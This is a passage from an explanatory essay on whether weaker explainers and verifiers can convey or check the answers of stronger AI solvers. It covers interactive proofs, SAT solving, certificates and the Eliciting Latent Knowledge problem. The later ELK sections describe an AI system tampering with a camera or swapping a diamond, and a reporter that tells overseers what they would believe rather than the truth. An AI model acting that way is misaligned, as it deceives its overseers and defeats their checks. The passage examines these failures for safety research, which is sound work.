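GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 at 81%, came second to last on this measure. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best models help weaker ones least, but the correlation is weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking came first although only two models were more accurate. Length matters more than accuracy, and longer reasoning was more helpful. Short, tidy explanations, like those Kim and Lee welcomed, may therefore leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

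The measure also predicted how well weak models could judge whether the reasoning was correct. In mathematics, they wrongly flagged far fewer correct solutions from models whose reasoning helped others. On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They think a small model can recheck a calculation but not a fact it hasn't learned. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a related pattern when a verifier can question the prover over several rounds. The strong results on graduate-level science questions came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep questioning the prover.

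Few of these researchers tested people. One exception is *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which people saw texts written by humans or by AI, with explanations from models trained to improve people's decisions. People were right an estimated 63.7% of the time with these explanations and 55.1% with the best alternative. But they would also do better if the explanations persuaded them of the right answer more often. Testing whether people can check an explanation requires including convincing explanations for wrong answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did in their pilot with ten people.

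## Must the explainer come close to the solver's ability?

The verifiers in OpenAI's experiment were far smaller than the provers whose solutions they judged, so a reader can be much weaker than the writer. Whether the writer can also be much weaker than the solver is a separate question. Part of the answer depends on what the writer can find out by putting questions to the solver. Explaining an answer takes at least five abilities:

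- *Following*: knowing what the answer is and what each part of it does.
- *Checking*: finding out whether the answer is right.
- *Answering "why not this instead?"*: showing what goes wrong with the alternative a reader has in mind.
- *Choosing what matters*: picking out the few facts that a reader needs from the many that are true.
- *Knowing the reader*: judging what the reader already understands.

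Following requires the least ability. The explainer needs to know the rules of the domain, such as the legal moves in chess or the effect of each Lean command, and even a program with fixed templates can apply those. The explainer can't get this ability from the solver, because without it the explainer couldn't understand the solver's replies. The other four abilities differ a lot in how much the solver can supply.

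### Getting an answer out of yes and no

The case for a weak explainer starts from the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In a *satisfiability* problem, one has a logical formula and wants to know whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Heule and colleagues turned the Pythagorean triples problem into this form. Suppose a solver answers such questions only with yes or no, and that it has answered yes for

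$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". An explainer that has no idea how to solve formulas can still recover a solution:

1. It asks whether there is a solution with $a$ true. The answer is no, so $a$ has to be false.
2. It asks whether there is a solution with $a$ false and $b$ true. The answer is yes, so it keeps $b$ true.
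3. It asks whether there is a solution with $a$ false, $b$ true and $c$ true. The answer is no, so $c$ has to be false.

The explainer then puts these values into the formula and finds that all four brackets are true. With $n$ variables, it needs at most $n$ more questions after the first. A formula with 1,000 variables has $2^{1000}$ possible assignments, but 1,000 more questions are enough. If the final assignment works, the formula is satisfiable even if some of the solver's replies were wrong.

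The same trick can extract a formal proof. The explainer asks whether there is a proof of at most 10,000 symbols that begins with a given text, and extends the text one symbol at a time. If the language has 100 symbols, the explainer can find the next symbol with seven questions by halving the set of candidates each time. The solver does all the mathematics, and after about 70,000 questions the explainer has a complete proof that Lean can check, though it may be as unreadable as any other formal proof.

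### When the answer is no

If we also require $c$ to be true, the formula above has no solution, so the solver answers "no" and gives us no solution to check by substitution. A proof by *resolution* is one kind of evidence for that answer. Its single rule takes two clauses (bracketed lists joined by "or"), one containing a variable and the other its negation, and combines them into one clause without that variable. From $\lnot a \lor c$ and $\lnot a \lor \lnot c$ we get $\lnot a$. Combining this with $a \lor b$ gives $b$, and combining $b$ with $\lnot b \lor \lnot c$ gives $\lnot c$, which contradicts the requirement that $c$ is true.

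This proof has four steps, but others are enormously long. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that if $n$ pigeons go into $n-1$ boxes, some box contains at least two (Worrell, lecture notes). The corresponding formula has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a box, a clause for each pigeon requiring that it goes somewhere, and a clause for each box and pair of pigeons forbidding them to share it. For 20 pigeons and 19 boxes this gives 380 variables and 3,630 clauses, and no assignment satisfies them all. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution proofs of such formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula.

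Yet a child can see why the pigeons don't fit. The proof is hard for resolution because the resolution rule cannot introduce new ideas. Haken notes that *extended resolution*, which also allows definitions, gives proofs of polynomial length. If 20 pigeons could fit in 19 boxes without sharing, a suitable definition could describe a new arrangement without the last pigeon and the last box. Any other pigeon that was in the last box moves into the box the last pigeon left. Now 19 pigeons fit in 18 boxes without sharing. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in one box without sharing, which is impossible.

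An explainer that summarised a resolution proof would not come across this definition, because no step of the proof uses it. Asking the solver about individual steps would not help either. The explainer would have to be better than the solver at inventing useful definitions, but it could be far worse at search. A person can invent the definition here, so placing solver and explainer on a single scale of ability is misleading.

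Haken's theorem leaves open whether some other kind of proof is always short. Satisfiability belongs to *NP*, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short, quickly checkable proof. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* that unsatisfiable formulas all have such proofs only if unsatisfiability is in NP too, which most computer scientists doubt. If unsatisfiability is not in NP, then for some formulas nobody, however able, can write out a complete proof short enough to check.

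### Convincing a reader by answering questions

A reader who can ask questions may be able to do better. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions. If the claim is true, an honest prover can always convince the verifier. If it is false, no prover can do so except with a small probability. The sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan does this for unsatisfiable formulas. To see how it works, take

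$$x \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land \lnot y.$$

The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial by replacing "not $x$" with $1-x$, "and" with multiplication, and "$A$ or $B$" with $1-(1-A)(1-B)$:

$$p(x,y) = x\,\big(1 - x(1-y)\big)(1-y).$$

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, $p$ is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all four assignments is the number of solutions. The prover claims that this sum is 0.

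1. The verifier asks for the sum over $y$ alone, as a polynomial in $x$. The prover sends $g(x) = x - x^2$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 0$, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates $g(5) = -20$. It asks for $p(5,y)$ as a polynomial in $y$, and the prover sends $h(y) = 5(1-y) - 25(1-y)^2$. The verifier checks that $h(0) + h(1) = -20$.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and calculates $h(3) = -110$. It then calculates $p(5,3)$ from the formula and also gets −110, so it accepts.

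If the formula did have a solution, the prover would have to send a false polynomial in step 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the random number almost certainly exposes a difference, which the prover must hide with another false polynomial. In the last step the verifier does its own calculation and catches the lie. (The real protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the numbers stay small.)

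The verifier does little work, but the prover in general has to be able to count a formula's solutions. If the formula has $n$ variables, the prover has to add up $2^{n-1}$ terms for its first message. Counting solutions is at least as hard as telling whether any exist, and probably much harder.

### A prover with only the solver's power

In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) asked how powerful a prover has to be, and their terms fit an explainer well. They call a proof system *competitive* if the prover needs only modest computing power and a solver that answers yes-or-no questions of the kind at issue. The procedure with $a$, $b$ and $c$ is a competitive proof that a formula has a solution.

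It is unknown whether a competitive prover can convince a weak verifier that a formula has no solution. Bellare and Goldwasser reported that all known protocols for this kind of problem needed a stronger prover. A 2004 blog post, *Is Satisfiability Checkable?*, lists as open the closely related question of whether someone can check a satisfiability solver's answer just by asking the solver about other formulas. *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (Arteche, Khaniki and colleagues, 2024) still describes the general question as a "well-known open problem", with the known protocol requiring a prover that can count a formula's solutions.

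Bellare and Goldwasser also showed that proving can be harder than deciding, under an unproven assumption about computations of doubly exponential length. They construct a problem in which the answer is almost always no. Among inputs of up to 1,000 symbols, for example, there might be only ten for which the answer could be yes, and anyone can tell which ten. If an explainer could find proofs by questioning the solver, it would learn only from questions about those ten inputs. It could replace the solver by running itself once for every combination of replies to those questions, which is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs, and checking whether any run ends in a valid proof. The explainer could then solve the problem alone, which the assumption rules out. So under this assumption, there are solvers whose yes-or-no answers carry too little information for anyone to build a proof from them.

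That problem is artificial, so they also looked for a natural one. Among numbers that share no factor with $N$, a number $x$ is a *quadratic residue* for $N$ if some square leaves the remainder $x$ when divided by $N$. For $N = 15$ the residues are 1 and 4, so 2 is not one. A prover with a yes-or-no solver can convince a verifier of this. The verifier secretly picks a random square, which leaves 1 or 4, and tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply it by 2, which would give 2 or 8. The verifier sends the result to the prover, who has to say how the coin fell. The prover can use the solver to find out, because 1 and 4 are residues and 2 and 8 are not. If the verifier multiplied by 4, which is a residue, the result would be 4 or 1 again, and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

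One can prove that a number *is* a residue by showing its square root. But finding the root, or proving in any other known way that it exists, requires the ability to factor $N$, and nobody knows how to get that ability in general from a solver that only recognises residues. For some special $N$, such as products of a fixed number of primes, a competitive prover is enough.

Real solvers usually produce more than a yes-or-no answer. Czerner and colleagues give the prover the solver's resolution proof. The prover's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of that proof, while the verifier's work grows mainly with the length of the formula. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, and the provers took about 150 times as long as a standard solver. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*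 (2024) describes an earlier protocol that worked only with an older style of resolution, whose proofs are much longer.

This helps with proofs that exist but are too long for the reader. It does not settle the open question, because resolution proofs of pigeonhole formulas are too long to produce at all. The new protocol also needs either two provers that cannot communicate or one that the verifier trusts to answer some questions without remembering earlier ones. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend it for safety, not security. It would catch a solver's mistakes, but a deliberately deceptive solver might get past it.

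### When the solver does an ordinary calculation

Some solvers do not need to search an astronomically large space. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of work first presented in 2008, is about calculations that a computer can finish in reasonable time but that the reader can't feasibly repeat. Earlier theorists had often let the prover be all-powerful and named it Merlin. Goldwasser and colleagues require an efficient prover, which they call a muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels.

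If a calculation splits into many parts that can run at the same time, the solver can prove that it did the work correctly with moderately more computation, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs to longer calculations that use limited memory. For these calculations, a solver that can find the answer can also convince a weaker verifier that it is correct.

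However, the reader learns only that the program ran correctly. If the program builds an endgame tablebase, a correct run establishes that a position is won. If the program is AlphaZero, a correct run establishes only that the network and the search chose 9.Bg5, not that 9.Bg5 is a good move.

These results are about convincing a reader that an answer is correct, not helping them understand why. At the end of the sum-check example, the verifier knows that the formula has no solution, but all it has is the numbers −20 and −110. A person would rather hear that $x$ must be true, so $y$ must be true, but the formula also requires $y$ to be false. None of the theorems covers whether the reader could handle the next formula, so they can't show that a weak explainer can make an answer understandable, or that a strong one is necessary.

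An explanation that contains everything a reader needs to verify the answer is also a convincing proof. So if no prover can convince a weak reader of an answer, no explanation can do so on its merits either, and the reader has to take something on trust.

### "Why not this instead?"

When a learner asks about a specific alternative, the explainer can get the answer from the solver. If the learner asks why White can't take a pawn, the explainer can play the capture and show the engine's reply. Similarly, it can use a solver to find a counterexample that shows why a theorem needs an assumption.

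It is harder for an explainer to borrow the engine's ability when the learner's alternative is vague. A learner who asks "why not just attack on the kingside?" has named a plan, not a move. The explainer has to work out the best version of that plan, move by move, before the engine can refute it. A poor player will pick a poor version, and the learner may rightly feel that the real question went unanswered. Follow-up questions also multiply. Three alternatives at each of five moves make $3^5 = 243$ lines, and someone has to decide which are worth showing.

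To answer other questions, the explainer must show that something does not exist, which is hard to prove. For example, a mathematician might ask why there isn't a shorter proof. If the solver looked for one and failed, that is some evidence that none exists, but it doesn't explain why.

### Choosing what matters

Suppose a program approves a loan if the applicant owns a house outright or meets all of nine other conditions, and one applicant meets all ten. An explainer that can't see the rule has to tell the applicant which facts settled the decision. It can drop the conditions one at a time and use a solver to check whether the decision could now change. If it drops house ownership first, the approval still holds because the other nine conditions are met. It then can't drop any of the nine, so its explanation lists all of them, although "you own your house" would have been enough.

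Starting with a different condition would have given the short answer, but with hundreds of conditions there are too many orders to try. Computer scientists call a set of facts that settles the answer a *certificate*. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) shows that an explainer with a satisfiability solver can find certificates efficiently in some cases. But even estimating the size of the smallest certificate for a particular input is intractable in general, even if every call to the solver takes a single step. This is a worst-case result, and the functions people care about may be easier, but it shows that an explainer can get every fact it asks for and still be unable to find the ones worth telling.

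A short explanation isn't necessarily an important one, either. An applicant who already knows that home owners get loans may care more about the nine conditions, since a friend who rents could meet those. Similarly, in the chess experiments, access to an engine made language models' comments more accurate but only partly helped them find the point of a move. Of the abilities that depend on the subject, judging what is important seems the most likely to require an explainer to be strong in the subject itself.

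### Saying what people expect

The solver provides no information about the reader. An explainer can learn about readers by asking them questions or by training on people's answers and ratings. That training creates a different risk, and a more capable explainer doesn't avoid it.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The predicting model must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video.

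They therefore attach a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". It plays the part of an explainer for the predictor. Its developers train it on cases that are simple enough for people to know the right answer, and hope that it will also be honest about the others. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, for example. The translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether that point is in the vault.
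- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data doesn't favour the translator. Any mistakes in the data favour the simulator, because if people mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, the translator disagrees with 10 labels and the simulator with none. In the hard cases, the simulator's answer is that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so.

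An explainer for a solver could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, a program proposes a molecule because a faulty laboratory instrument gave similar ones high scores. A direct translator would mention the scores from that laboratory. A human simulator would give a chemist's reasons for liking the molecule, and the chemists rating its explanations would approve. Training on raters' approval, rather than only on agreement with labels that people are sure of, favours the simulator even more, because raters also reward confident answers about cases they don't understand.

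The human simulator needs a good model of people but no particular skill at the solver's task. The direct translator may not need much skill either, because it reuses the predictor's work of figuring out what is going on. Training could produce either one. Making the explainer more capable doesn't determine which, and it may make the simulation of people more convincing.

### Telling the two apart

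One remedy is to improve the training data by having people label harder cases with more time, more cameras or help from other AI systems. But a reporter could then learn to simulate a person with all that help, and it would go wrong in the cases that still fool that person. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of such improvements and argue that none solves the problem. They also don't want to rely on more sensors, because a strong enough system might get around them.

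Another approach is to reward reporters that are simple or fast. This works only if translating the predictor's representation of the world is simpler than simulating what a person would say. If that representation is very different from people's, the translation could be long and complicated, and a rough model of a person's answers might be shorter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, thinks the core difficulty is learning to map an AI system's model of the world to a human's. ARC later held a competition for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator tends to say that everything is fine. The reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would think there was a 10% chance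 of theft, the reporter could say "stolen" in a random 10% of such cases. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without conveying anything the predictor knew.

Developers could also try to build a reporter that is bad at modelling people. This would make simulation difficult, but an explainer has to know its reader. They could instead split the job between one component that turns the solver's state into plain facts and another that words those facts for the reader but may not add any. Miller's idea of letting a language model choose only the style of a rule-made proof is similar. The split works for proofs because Lean's record already consists of facts that people can name. For a neural network's internal state, someone has to train the first component, probably with human labels, which brings back the original problem.

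Later experiments use probes, which are weighted sums fitted to a model's internal state, like those researchers fitted to AlphaZero's. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns inside a model that point to the truth even when its output is misleading. A probe has the advantage of being much too simple to simulate a person. But a language model may represent what people would say, and a probe fitted to cases where people are right could pick up that pattern instead of the truth. Researchers can tell which of the two the probe found only on questions whose answers they know.

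For many solvers, editing the input and running the solver again is a more direct test of an explanation. In an edited chess position, a human simulator's reasons would predict the move a strong player expects, and would fail only where the engine's deeper analysis leads to a different move. This test doesn't help with the diamond, where the question is about a hidden fact in the world, not the system's next choice.

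It is also uncertain how likely training is to produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject any training method if they can describe one plausible way it could fail, because they want methods that work even in the worst case. That standard makes sense for a system that guards something irreplaceable, but it gives little indication of how often training would go wrong. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The simulator has an advantage when the data contains people's mistakes, but nobody has measured how large that advantage is for a solver beyond human ability.

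The probes find only concepts that people have already named, and even a perfect direct translator would have the same limit. It could answer any question a person knows how to ask, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. But if the solver chose its answer because of a concept that people lack, the translator's honest replies would not mention that concept.
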